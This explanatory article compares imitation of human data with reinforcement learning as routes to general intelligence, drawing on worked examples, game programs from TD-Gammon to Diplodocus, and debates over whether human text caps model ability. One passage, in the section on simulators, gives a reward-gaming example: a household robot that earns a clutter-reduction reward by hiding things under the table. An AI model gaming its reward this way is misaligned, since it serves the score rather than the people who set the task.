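# Learning from experience versus imitating human data as the route to general intelligence

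## Learning from examples and learning from trial and error

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems today acquire their abilities from data, not from rules written by a programmer. Two methods account for much of this learning. In imitation learning, the system is trained to produce outputs that resemble examples, usually of things people wrote or did. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system acts, a person or a program scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, go through a long stage of imitation learning and then usually a shorter stage of RL.

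Researchers disagree about how far each method can take a machine towards general intelligence, meaning roughly the ability to handle the whole range of tasks that people handle. Some, led by the RL researchers Richard Sutton and David Silver, think a system that copies people will end up about as capable as they are, and can only surpass them through its own trial and error. Others think a system trained on the writing of millions of people can outdo any one of them. Still others agree that trial and error is necessary but think a language model is the best starting point for it. If imitation does level off near human ability, forecasts that extrapolate from the growth of text training will need another basis. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, is already backing Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build systems that go "beyond the limits of human knowledge".

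### One task, learned both ways

Suppose a telephone company wants a program to route calls. (The numbers here are invented.) A customer complains about being charged for a broadband line that does not work, and the program can send the call to billing, technical support or cancellations. Billing resolves 60 per cent of such calls, technical support 20 per cent, and cancellations 80 per cent, because its staff can both refund money and book an engineer. Nobody at the company has worked out these rates. Human operators, out of habit, send 80 per cent of these calls to billing and 10 per cent to each of the other desks.

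A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so the operators' policy for this call is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The environment is whatever the program acts on and gets observations from, here the callers and the desks. The reward is a number the learner receives that measures how good an outcome was, here 1 for a solved call and 0 for an unsolved one.

An imitation learner learns from a log of past calls, which records what each caller said and where the operator sent the call. For each call, training computes a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the program gave to the operator's choice. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.61 for 0.01. Training then adjusts the program to lower the average loss.

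| Program's policy (billing, technical, cancellations) | Average loss on the operators' log | Calls solved per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 1.10 | 53 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 (the operators' own habits) | 0.64 | 58 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 4.15 | 79 |

The loss is lowest when the program's probabilities exactly match the operators' frequencies. It doesn't measure whether the broadband was fixed, and the policy that solves the most calls has by far the highest loss because it disagrees with the operators nine times in ten.

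A reinforcement learner needs no log, but it has to see the outcome of each call. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 0.5 for every desk and, after each call, moves the estimate for the desk it chose a tenth of the way towards the result. If cancellations solves a call, its estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and if technical support fails to solve one, its estimate falls to 0.45. If the learner sends nine calls in ten to the desk with the highest estimate and picks a desk at random for the tenth, then after a thousand calls or so its estimates fluctuate around 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8. It now solves about 77 calls in 100, and about 80 once it stops picking at random.

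The random picks are exploration. They leave about three more calls in every hundred unsolved, which hurts real customers, but a program that always chose the desk with the best results so far might settle on billing early and never learn how well the cancellations desk solves calls.

What the learner maximises is the expected total reward:

J = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here r₁ to r_T are the rewards at each step, and E is the average over all the ways events might unfold under the program's policy. The sum matters once a task has several steps. Suppose the program can ask the caller a question before routing, with a penalty of 0.05 for the caller's time, and the answer lets it choose a desk that solves 90 per cent of calls. The question by itself earns −0.05, but asking and then routing earns 0.85 on average, more than the 0.80 from sending every call straight to cancellations. To discover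 this, training has to give the question some credit for a success that comes later, a difficulty known as credit assignment. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, explains it with games, where the player finishes the whole game before learning whether a given move was any good.

One remedy is a value function, a learned estimate of the future reward to expect from a situation. If the program has learned that "caller on the line, answer known" is worth 0.90, it can immediately value asking the question at −0.05 plus 0.90, or 0.85. The Bellman equation, a central concept in textbooks such as *Learning to Play* (2026), defines the value of a situation in this way, through the value of the situations that follow it. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard text, Sutton and Barto (2018) identify trial-and-error search and delayed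 reward as the two most distinctive features of reinforcement learning, and the routing program's task involves both. An imitation learner would not find the question, because the operators never ask one and the log therefore contains no example.

Imitation still has large advantages. The copying program works tolerably from the first day, while the reinforcement learner starts by guessing. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) points out that reinforcement learning may need thousands or millions of interaction steps, whereas imitation has a direct target to learn from. Reinforcement learning also needs someone to supply the reward. A call centre can check whether the customer rings back, but nobody has an equally simple test for a good essay.

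### How a language model is built

Language models use both methods, in a fairly settled order. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Much as in the routing example, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the loss is minus the log of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the same objective with the sign reversed, as a sum of log probabilities to maximise. Minimising the loss pushes the model's probabilities towards how often each continuation follows in human writing. The model picks up grammar, facts and habits of reasoning because they help it make these predictions. It picks up common mistakes for the same reason, at least where nothing in the preceding text marks the writer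 as careful or careless.

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows a large pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It gives the right name, then continues with unrelated fragments about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Developers therefore fine-tune the model on examples of requests with good answers, using the same loss as in pretraining and changing only the data.

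The next stage is reinforcement learning from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and that prediction serves as the reward. According to Lambert, this stage mostly shapes style and adds a smaller gain in ability. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code. The model writes several answers to one problem, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. If right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and two answers in eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing.

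That last case explains much of why developers begin with imitation, because the model has to produce some right answers before RL can strengthen them. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of many such training runs on one or a few processors, Verma (2026) recommends getting fine-tuning on examples right first, then giving partial credit if the reward is still zero.

The order has exceptions. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers left out human preferences because a program could check every task in their RL data, and a learned reward model would only have added noise.

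*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full training recipe for a family of models, including the size of each stage. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The version that reasons at length before answering was then trained on about 2.3 million fine-tuning examples, 200,000 preference pairs and roughly 100,000 RL problems. Pretraining and its extensions took about 47 of the 56 days spent on the larger model. The smaller model scored 57.6 per cent on a 2025 mathematics competition after fine-tuning, 62.7 after preference training and 64.6 after RL. On a test of following precise instructions, it scored 77.9, 75.9 and 88.2 at the same stages.

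Those scores don't show that imitation alone accounts for nearly all of Olmo 3's performance, because other models wrote most of the fine-tuning answers, and one of the main ones, DeepSeek R1, owed much of its reasoning to reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 therefore learned some of what it copied indirectly from another system's trial and error. The preference pairs also came from models, with a strong model writing the preferred answer and a much weaker one writing the rejected answer. Ettinger and colleagues chose this method after finding that further fine-tuning on the strong model's reasoning made Olmo 3 worse, which they took as a sign that learning from imitation was close to saturation. That finding is about copying one particular teacher, so it does not settle what human data in general can provide.

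### Where the data come from

Whether a system learns by copying or by reward is a separate question from where its data come from. Human behavioural data record what people said or did, as in essays, code, game moves or operators' logs. Recorded observations are data about the world that someone other than the learner gathered, such as temperatures, protein structures or fault readings on a broadband line. Experience is data that the learner's own actions and their consequences produce. In *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton defines it as the sensations and actions of an agent's ordinary interaction with the world, and holds that learning from labelled examples does not involve experience.

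The distinction between human data and experience is not sharp. A web corpus consists of human behaviour, but it contains many measurements that people copied into it. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, note that the two are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience.

The differences between the sources still matter. If the operators' log also recorded whether each call was solved, a program could learn from the few calls sent to cancellations that this desk solves 80 per cent of them. It could then route calls better than every operator who goes by habit, without having routed any itself. But it could not learn the value of a question that no operator ever asked.

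### Three claims

People often conflate three claims in this dispute. The ceiling claim is that a system that learns only from human data cannot go much beyond human competence. Silver and Sutton make a hedged version of it, writing that imitation can reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level" but probably cannot, on its own, reach superhuman intelligence across many important topics. The necessity claim is that general or superhuman intelligence requires learning from the agent's own experience. Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026) attributes a strong version to Silver, that reinforcement learning is the only way to build AI that surpasses human knowledge. The starting-point claim is that a language model pretrained on human text is the wrong foundation for learning from experience.

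Silver and Sutton make the first two claims in their 2025 essay, but not the claim about the starting point. They judged existing technology a strong enough foundation, and one of their main examples, the mathematics program AlphaProof, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians before generating a hundred million more. Silver's company has since taken a stricter position, at least as its investors describe it. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe a system meant to discover all knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining.

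Someone can accept that copying people takes a system no further than human level and still deny that it needs trial and error to go beyond that. On this view, records of what happened in the world do not have the same limit, and a system can learn from them without acting. LeCun's example of major progress in science, the prediction of protein structures, fits this view, although he adds that the models that do it well are highly specialised.

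Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that intelligence requires learning from experience, but not that it has to start there. They imagine an intelligent agent that is a language model with tools and a memory, which earns money on the internet and keeps the methods that pay best. Their claim that experience is necessary is true partly by definition, since they count learning from experience among the four properties that make up intelligence. A reader who judges intelligence by performance need not accept that claim.

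The claim that experience is necessary implies a human-level ceiling on imitation only under some wordings. If superhuman ability of any kind requires experience, a system without it cannot exceed human level. If only general intelligence requires experience, a system might learn from text to surpass people in law or chemistry and still fail to adapt to an unfamiliar job over several months.

LeCun comes close to making only the starting-point claim. He wants to start from world models instead of language models. World models learn to predict what will happen next, including the effects of the agent's own actions. Most of their training would be prediction from video and other sensor data. Reward plays a small part, and Sutton quotes him calling it "the cherry on top of the cake of intelligence". But LeCun doesn't hold the starting-point claim entirely on its own, because a model that predicts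 the effects of actions needs data in which something acts.

### Human level, and above whom

All three claims compare systems with human ability, but what counts as human ability shifts in the course of many arguments. In the call centre, a newcomer who guesses solves 53 calls in 100, the typical trained operator solves 58, and the best operator might solve 70. A program that solves 80 is better than all of them. Each of the first three figures could be called "human level", and a program that copied the whole log would reach a different level from one that copied only the best operator's calls. Silver and Sutton contrast "competent" with "superhuman" but don't classify the range between the ordinary expert and the best person alive, so a language model that outperforms most professionals neither refutes nor supports their view.

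"Beyond every human" is also ambiguous. It may mean better than any single person working alone, or it may mean adding to what humanity as a whole knows. Silver and Sutton mean the second, more demanding sense when they write of new theorems and scientific breakthroughs that lie outside existing human data. LeCun objects to using human intelligence as the standard, arguing that it is specialised and that a 30-dollar gadget beats most people at chess. A system can therefore be superhuman at one task and worse than a child at another, and a single rating of its level would obscure that difference.

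Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that an imitation learner is not generally meant to outperform the expert, though they discuss methods that are exceptions. The word "expert" can mislead, because in this field it means the source of the examples, which may be a person, a group or another program. Some of the methods they survey exist because the expert's examples are poor.

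## 1989 to 2021: game programs with and without human examples

Games let researchers directly compare copying experts with learning by trial and error, because programs trained in different ways can play each other. Trial and error mostly did better in backgammon and Go, but in the video game StarCraft II and the board game Diplomacy, programs trained without examples of human play did badly.

### Backgammon

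In 1989 the program Neurogammon won the backgammon championship at the International Computer Olympiad. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, had trained it to imitate recorded expert games. Its input was the number of checkers on each point, plus a few measurements that Tesauro had designed to capture what experts look for, such as the strength of a blockade. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, rates it a strong intermediate player.

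Tesauro's next program, TD-Gammon, learned without human examples. It is a neural network that estimates each side's chances of winning from a given position. To choose a move, it scores every position it could legally reach and picks the best one. It started with random weights and played both sides, at first so aimlessly that some games lasted thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people.

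TD-Gammon improved through temporal difference learning, a method Sutton developed in the 1980s. In an example with invented numbers, White has left a single checker exposed and the network estimates White's chance of winning at 0.60. Black then rolls the number that hits the checker, and the network lowers its estimate to 0.45. Nobody knows the true chance in either position, but the second estimate is probably better because it takes account of one more roll of the dice. The method therefore treats the fall of 0.15 as an error in the first estimate and moves that estimate part of the way towards the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first estimate changes from 0.60 to 0.585.

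The moves that led to the exposed checker deserve some of the blame, and a parameter λ (lambda) between 0 and 1 sets how much. If λ is 0.7, the estimate for the position one step earlier falls by 0.7 × 0.015, or about 0.011, and the one before that by about 0.007. A network doesn't store a separate number for each position, so training changes its weights w instead:

Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) (∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + …)

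Here Yₜ is the estimate at step t, α is the learning rate, and ∇Yₜ is the change in the weights that would raise that estimate fastest. After the last move, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁. That result is the only outside feedback on the play, and over many games its effect spreads back from the estimates for endgame positions to those for the opening.

A network that received only the raw board as input matched Neurogammon after playing 200,000 games against itself, although Neurogammon had both expert games and hand-designed measurements to learn from. When Tesauro gave the self-taught network those measurements too, it became far stronger than any earlier program. In 1991 the first full version lost to three leading players by 13 points over 51 games, about a quarter of a point per game. A later version lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.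 These versions learned without examples of human moves, but they still relied on human knowledge because people had chosen part of their input.

Some of those moves were wrong. For 30 years nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving one checker from the 6 point to the 5 point, so a program that imitated the experts of 1990 would have learned that move. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured splitting the two rearmost checkers instead. A few top players tried it and won tournaments, and by 1995 the old move had almost vanished from competition.

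Tesauro was cautious about extending the result to other games. He thought the dice had helped a great deal, because they push a self-taught player into positions it would never choose. In a game without dice, such as chess or Go, a program playing itself might settle into a narrow set of positions and develop a terrible strategy that happens to work against its own play.

### Go

For about two decades, programs that learned Go by self-play stayed at a weak amateur level. The game offers around 250 legal moves a turn and lasts around 150 turns, which makes far too many possibilities to search exhaustively. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which combined imitation of human moves with self-play. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first trained a network to predict human moves from 30 million positions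 played on an online Go server. The network picked the human's move in 57.0 per cent of positions it had not seen, against 44.4 per cent for the best rival system.

They then made a copy of this network and let it play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original. Without looking ahead, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program. The best previous network trained only by imitation had won 11 per cent against Pachi.

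In real matches AlphaGo looked ahead with a tree search, using one network to propose moves and a value network to estimate who would win from the positions they led to. The human-trained network proposed better moves for this search than the self-taught one, although the self-taught one was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues attributed this to variety, since people choose among several promising moves while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Value estimates, however, worked better when they were based on the self-taught network's games. Training the value network on complete human games worked badly because successive positions differ by a single stone but share the same final result. The network memorised how particular games had ended, and its error on new games was about twice its training error. Training it instead on thirty million positions, each from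 a different self-play game, nearly closed that gap.

In March 2016 a later version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. In the second game it played the now famous Move 37. Players learn to make this type of move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. The program had begun by copying people, but in an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Silver calls the move an idea that people had neither known nor anticipated.

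AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, no longer used human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes one network with two outputs, a probability for each move (p) and an estimate of who will win (v). For example, the network might give move A a probability of 0.5 and move B only 0.1. The search then runs 1,600 simulations, finds that B leads somewhere better than expected, and tries B in 1,000 of them. The program now plays B with a probability of about 0.63. It finishes the game against itself in this way and records the winner. Training then moves the network's 0.1 for B towards 0.63, and its estimate v towards the actual result z. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

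The loss that training minimises is

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where π is the set of probabilities from the search, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The middle term is the same loss that the call-routing program used to copy human operators. AlphaGo Zero was copying too, but its teacher was its own search, which was always somewhat better than the network it taught.

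After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. The developers also trained the same network architecture on human games from the online server, which gave a much fairer comparison than Tesauro's two programs. The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better, at 54.3 per cent against 49.0, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many of the corner sequences that players had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them for variations of its own, which Silver says professionals now study.

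Silver and colleagues wrote that even reliable expert data may impose "a ceiling" on systems trained to copy it. Quanta Magazine (2017) went further, reporting that AlphaGo Zero had removed "a primary limit on how smart machines can become". Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quoted the computer scientist Satinder Singh as saying that programs based on reinforcement learning can do much better than those that rely on human expertise. People later cited how quickly AlphaGo Zero learned in arguments about how suddenly AI might improve.

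The Go results support the claim that imitation alone has a ceiling, though the human games in the comparison came from amateurs. They provide much weaker evidence about whether human data makes a bad starting point. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it beat the strongest professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. But Master also had hand-made input features and an older method of evaluating positions, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from its human start.

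DeepMind's AlphaZero, first described in December 2017, extended the method from Go to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It learned all three with a single algorithm and no human games, and beat a leading program in each. MuZero, from 2019, learned its own model of the game, so its search did not need the rules. The model predicted rewards, good moves and likely winners several steps ahead. MuZero matched AlphaZero on the board games and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. It still had to play an enormous number of games in a simulator that applied the rules and kept the score.

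### StarCraft

StarCraft II is much harder to explore than Go. Two players build economies and armies in real time, each sees only part of the map, and there are about 10²⁶ possible actions at every step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a program first trained to imitate human games. Imitation alone placed it above 84 per cent of ranked players, and reinforcement learning against a large league of other versions of the program then took it above 99.8 per cent.

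They also tested how much each use of human data contributed. On the rating scale below, a program that does nothing scores 0, the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418, and its "elite" opponent scores 603.

| Version of AlphaStar | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
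| The same, also using strategies sampled from human games | 1,540 |

Without human data, AlphaStar could not match the "very easy" opponent. Vinyals and colleagues explain why with the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. Its first clumsy attempts to build aircraft will make it lose more often, so the reward steers it away from them, and it will almost never find the thousands of correct steps needed to use aircraft well. It can learn from human games that aircraft are an option. Imitating human games only at the start of training added little, because reinforcement learning soon erased the human habits. Most of the gain came from keeping the program close to human play throughout training.

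These tests used one map and one match-up, left out the specialist opponents that the full league used to find weaknesses, and capped training at 10 billion steps. They show how much human data helped with that amount of training. With far more computation, a program might find the aircraft by itself.

### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack only if the two orders match exactly, so players need to cooperate to make much progress. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages and have to read each other's intentions from their moves. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DipNet, the first program to apply deep learning to this version. DipNet learned to imitate people from more than 150,000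 human games, then trained further through self-play.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program, DORA, without human games. It was superhuman in a two-player variant, with an average score of 78 per cent against top players. In the full game, one DORA scored 11.0 per cent against six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human data, where an equal player would score one seventh, or 14.3 per cent. One SearchBot scored 1.1 per cent against six DORAs. Each program did badly among unfamiliar players, and so did DORAs from separate training runs. Two of these scored 7.5 and 3.2 per cent when each played alone against six copies of the other.

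In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can converge on a strategy that does not lose on average to anyone. This guarantee doesn't extend to games where players have to cooperate, because many sets of habits may work. If one group always attacks in the north and another always attacks in the south, both do well, but a player who moves between them will support attacks that never come. More computation doesn't help self-play find the habits people have, because nothing in the rules favours them.

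Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept self-play but tied it to human behaviour. Each simulated player maximised

u − λ · D(π‖τ)

where u is its expected score, τ is a policy that imitates people, and D measures how far its own policy π departs from τ. A large λ makes a player behave like a person, and a small one lets it chase the score. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in temporal difference learning.) During training the players drew different values of λ, so their program, Diplodocus, learned to do well among more and less human-like company. It then played with a very small λ itself.

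Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplodocus in 200 games, each with one program and six people who did not know which player was the machine. Two versions of Diplodocus came first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games, and DORA came 32nd. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. Its lead over DORA is much clearer.

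This result shows a limit of self-play but does not refute the necessity claim. Diplodocus needed human data to learn how its partners behaved, but a program that could play enough games against real people might have learned the same thing from experience. Nobody can arrange millions of such games, so Diplodocus learned by imitating people instead.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and "Reward is Enough"

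In March 2019 Sutton argued in a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson", that over seven decades AI researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but then progress stalls, and general methods that can use ever more computation overtake these programs. He named search and learning as two such methods, and his examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

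The essay mainly argues against relying on knowledge that researchers write in by hand, though it is often read as an argument against human data. Speech recognition and computer vision, two of the successes it cites, advanced by learning from examples that people had labelled. In 2025, people began to dispute whether language models follow the lesson or break it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had replied to the essay within days of its publication, in "A Better Lesson", that the successful systems contain plenty of human design too. AlphaGo Zero partly fits his description, since its developers matched the network to the grid of the board and built in the fact that a rotated position is equivalent to the original. AlphaStar is a harder case for Sutton, though he could answer that its human games are the kind of early help that stops mattering as computation grows. The test with 10 billion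 steps can't settle whether they are.

Two years later Silver, Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in "Reward is Enough" and proposed that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". In one of their examples, a squirrel that seeks food has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with rival squirrels to do well, so it develops perception, memory and social skill in pursuit of a single goal. They conjectured that a good enough reinforcement learner in a rich enough environment would develop general intelligence in the same way.

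Peter Vamplew and colleagues answered in 2022 with "Scalar reward is not enough". They argued that animals have several needs at once, and that a single number hides which of them is unmet. An agent that tracks the needs separately can adjust quickly when priorities change. They also thought that an agent pursuing one number without limit would be unsafe. A defender can reply that any agent has to settle on one action, so some overall ranking must exist, but that reply does not address the safety concern.

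David Abel and colleagues, including Precup and Singh, raised a more technical objection in 2021. "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation and action. For example, a robot passes two junctions, and its owner wants it to turn left at both or right at both. The rewards for left-left and right-right add up to the same total as those for left-right and right-left, because each pair of routes contains all four possible rewards once. So the two acceptable routes can't both score higher than the two unacceptable ones. The problem goes away if the robot's record of its situation includes its first turn, so the objection is as much about how designers describe the situation as about reward itself.

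The hypothesis sets no limit on how long learning may take, which is the main practical problem in using it to choose between imitating human data and learning from experience. Without human data, AlphaStar had a clear reward for winning but learned almost nothing from it in the time allowed.

### Why these methods stayed in simulators

In 1995, Tesauro described most of the obstacle to learning from experience outside games. A computer can simulate the whole of a board game, so a program's experience is limited only by its owner's computing budget. In robotics and financial trading, the other uses he considered, events happen in real time and past data is limited. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play the 4.9 million games that AlphaGo Zero played in three days. AlphaGo Zero also relied on the exact rules of Go to look ahead. Its neural network was rated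 3,055 Elo without search, and the full program was rated 5,185.

Some uses outside games succeeded, such as controlling plasma in a fusion reactor in 2022, but there too the program learned in a physics simulator before running on the real machine.

The other requirement is a reward that a program can compute exactly, and even Go needed some adjustment to its scoring. The usual scoring methods assume that the players have finished marking out their territory, but self-taught beginners often stop before then. Silver and colleagues therefore trained AlphaGo Zero under different scoring rules that give a result for any position. Most tasks people want a machine to do have no exact scoring rules. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and could earn the reward by hiding things under the table.

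## 2018 to 2023: the argument that human text sets a ceiling

Researchers training models on text needed neither a simulator nor scoring rules, because people had already written the documents and researchers could check each prediction against the actual next word. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, had first tried to apply trial-and-error learning to more tasks. Its 2016 Universe platform let programs use a keyboard and mouse in more than a thousand games and web pages. But a program that clicks at random rarely completes even a simple web form, so it rarely gets a reward it could learn from.

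Training models to predict text went better. The first GPT model (2018) was trained on several thousand books, GPT-2 (2019) on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and GPT-3 (2020) on about 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 could translate, answer trivia questions, do simple arithmetic and write passable news stories, and it often picked up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Nobody had defined a reward for any of these tasks, whereas AlphaZero had learned three games and needed a program that applied the rules of each.

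The breadth came from the amount of training text. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) estimates that a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while models such as Llama 3 train on as many as 15 trillion, more than a thousand times what anyone could read in a lifetime.

### The argument in steps

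Many people concluded that a system built this way could be very broad but could never be better than its sources. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training lowers the model's average loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each continuation.
2. Perfect training would therefore reproduce the distribution of human text.
3. A system that reproduces this distribution writes what people would write in the same circumstances.
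4. So the best possible result of training on human text is a human-like writer.

The first premise is a matter of arithmetic. If p stands for people's probabilities and q for the model's, then

average loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) measures how unpredictable the people are, and training cannot reduce it. D measures how far the model is from them, and it is zero only when q equals p. In the call-centre example, H is 0.64, and the program that sent nearly every caller to cancellations had a D of 3.51, although it solved the most calls. Training that program further on the log would make it repeat more of the operators' mistakes.

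One participant in the debate recalled hearing a shorter version of this argument from skilled engineers at Google, who thought even a huge network must level off at human intelligence because the internet is only that intelligent.

Even if human text sets a ceiling, the ceiling may be high. A model predicts the next word from everything before it, so it should continue a mathematics paper as a mathematician would and a contract as a lawyer would. A model that did this in every field would match good practitioners in all of them, which no person does. Imitators can also outperform the people they copy by averaging out individual mistakes.

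### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about advanced AI, argued that GPT models are predictors, not imitators. He accepted that they are trained to predict human text, but argued that predicting it perfectly would take more than human ability.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, then the first prime, then the second. If the writer picks 613 and 877 at random, the line reads "537601, 613, 877". Writing it takes one multiplication, but predicting the first prime from 537601 requires factorising. A predictor that can't factorise and gives each of the 143 three-digit primes an equal probability has a loss of 4.96. One that can factorise gives 613 and 877 a probability of 1/2 each, which lowers the loss to 0.69. The second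 prime then follows by division. If the primes are a thousand digits long, a computer can still multiply them in a moment, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the factors.

The other example uses a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a string of fixed length. The string is easy to compute, but with a good hash function the only known way to recover the text is to guess. Suppose a page gives the hash of a password and then the password itself, eight random letters. The writer chose the password before computing the hash, but the predictor sees the hash first and has to find one password among about 209 billion. Its loss on the password is 26.1 if it can't break the hash and close to zero if it can. A fast computer could try every eight-letter password, but not every forty-letter one.

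A system that only had to write convincing pairs of hashes and passwords could choose a password, compute its hash and print the hash first, just as the person did. A language model can't do this in training, because its loss depends on how well it predicts the particular password that the person chose. Yudkowsky extended the point to ordinary writing. People make errors, and predicting an error can take more understanding than making it. People also spend days on a paragraph that the model has to predict word by word. Some text, such as the results in a scientific paper, records events that even its author could not have predicted.

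The examples show that nothing in the training target stops at human level, but they show less about what a perfect predictor would write. If such a line began with a two-thousand-digit product, the predictor would write the factors, which no person could do. If a page were headed as a proof of a famous unsolved conjecture, it would usually write a mistaken proof, because that is what most often follows such headings, though it might well be able to write a correct one.

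### A hard target and what training reaches

Critics of Yudkowsky's argument mostly agreed that prediction has no human-level cap, but they doubted that the difficulty of perfect prediction reveals much about real models. One early critic pointed out that some people try to predict lottery numbers, and the difficulty of that task doesn't show how clever they are. The same critic noted that people also learn by prediction, and that predicting everything a person's senses might register, including the readings of a particle detector, is just as open-ended as predicting text.

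The objection is clearer in a variant of rock-paper-scissors where each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than most research mathematics. A program that trains on it will probably win a third of its games, the same as by guessing, and learn nothing difficult.

Training also favours whatever lowers the loss most. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, moves them in small steps towards a lower average loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one token in ten million belongs to a list where factorising would help, and that factorising would lower the loss on each of those tokens by 4 units. The average loss would fall by 0.0000004 per token. A slight improvement in predicting ordinary grammar that lowered the loss on every token by 0.001 would reduce the average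 2,500 times as much, so a network of limited size will use its capacity for grammar.

Yudkowsky replied that the argument was meant only to refute the idea that a system trained on human text cannot become smarter than the people who wrote it. The critics agreed that this idea is wrong. The argument leaves open how far beyond people a real model gets, with real data and a network of limited size.

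Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, proposed a test of where a model's useful thinking comes from. The model predicts how a news story will turn out, first directly and then by predicting what a person would write while reasoning through the story step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, much of the model's ability comes from copying the steps that people take. Christiano thought each method was better in some ways, but that copying human steps was more useful for most economically valuable work. He also expected AI to transform the world well before any model came close to perfect prediction. If he is right, the argument about perfect predictors is correct but has little bearing on the systems people will build.

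### Better than people at guessing the next word

Language models were already better than people at predicting the next token, the task they are trained on, before this exchange took place. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages of web text, showing them the right answer after each guess. Across 18,530 guesses, people were right 29 per cent of the time on average and GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time. Even a model with only 125 million parameters (adjustable weights) did better than every participant. Practice barely helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

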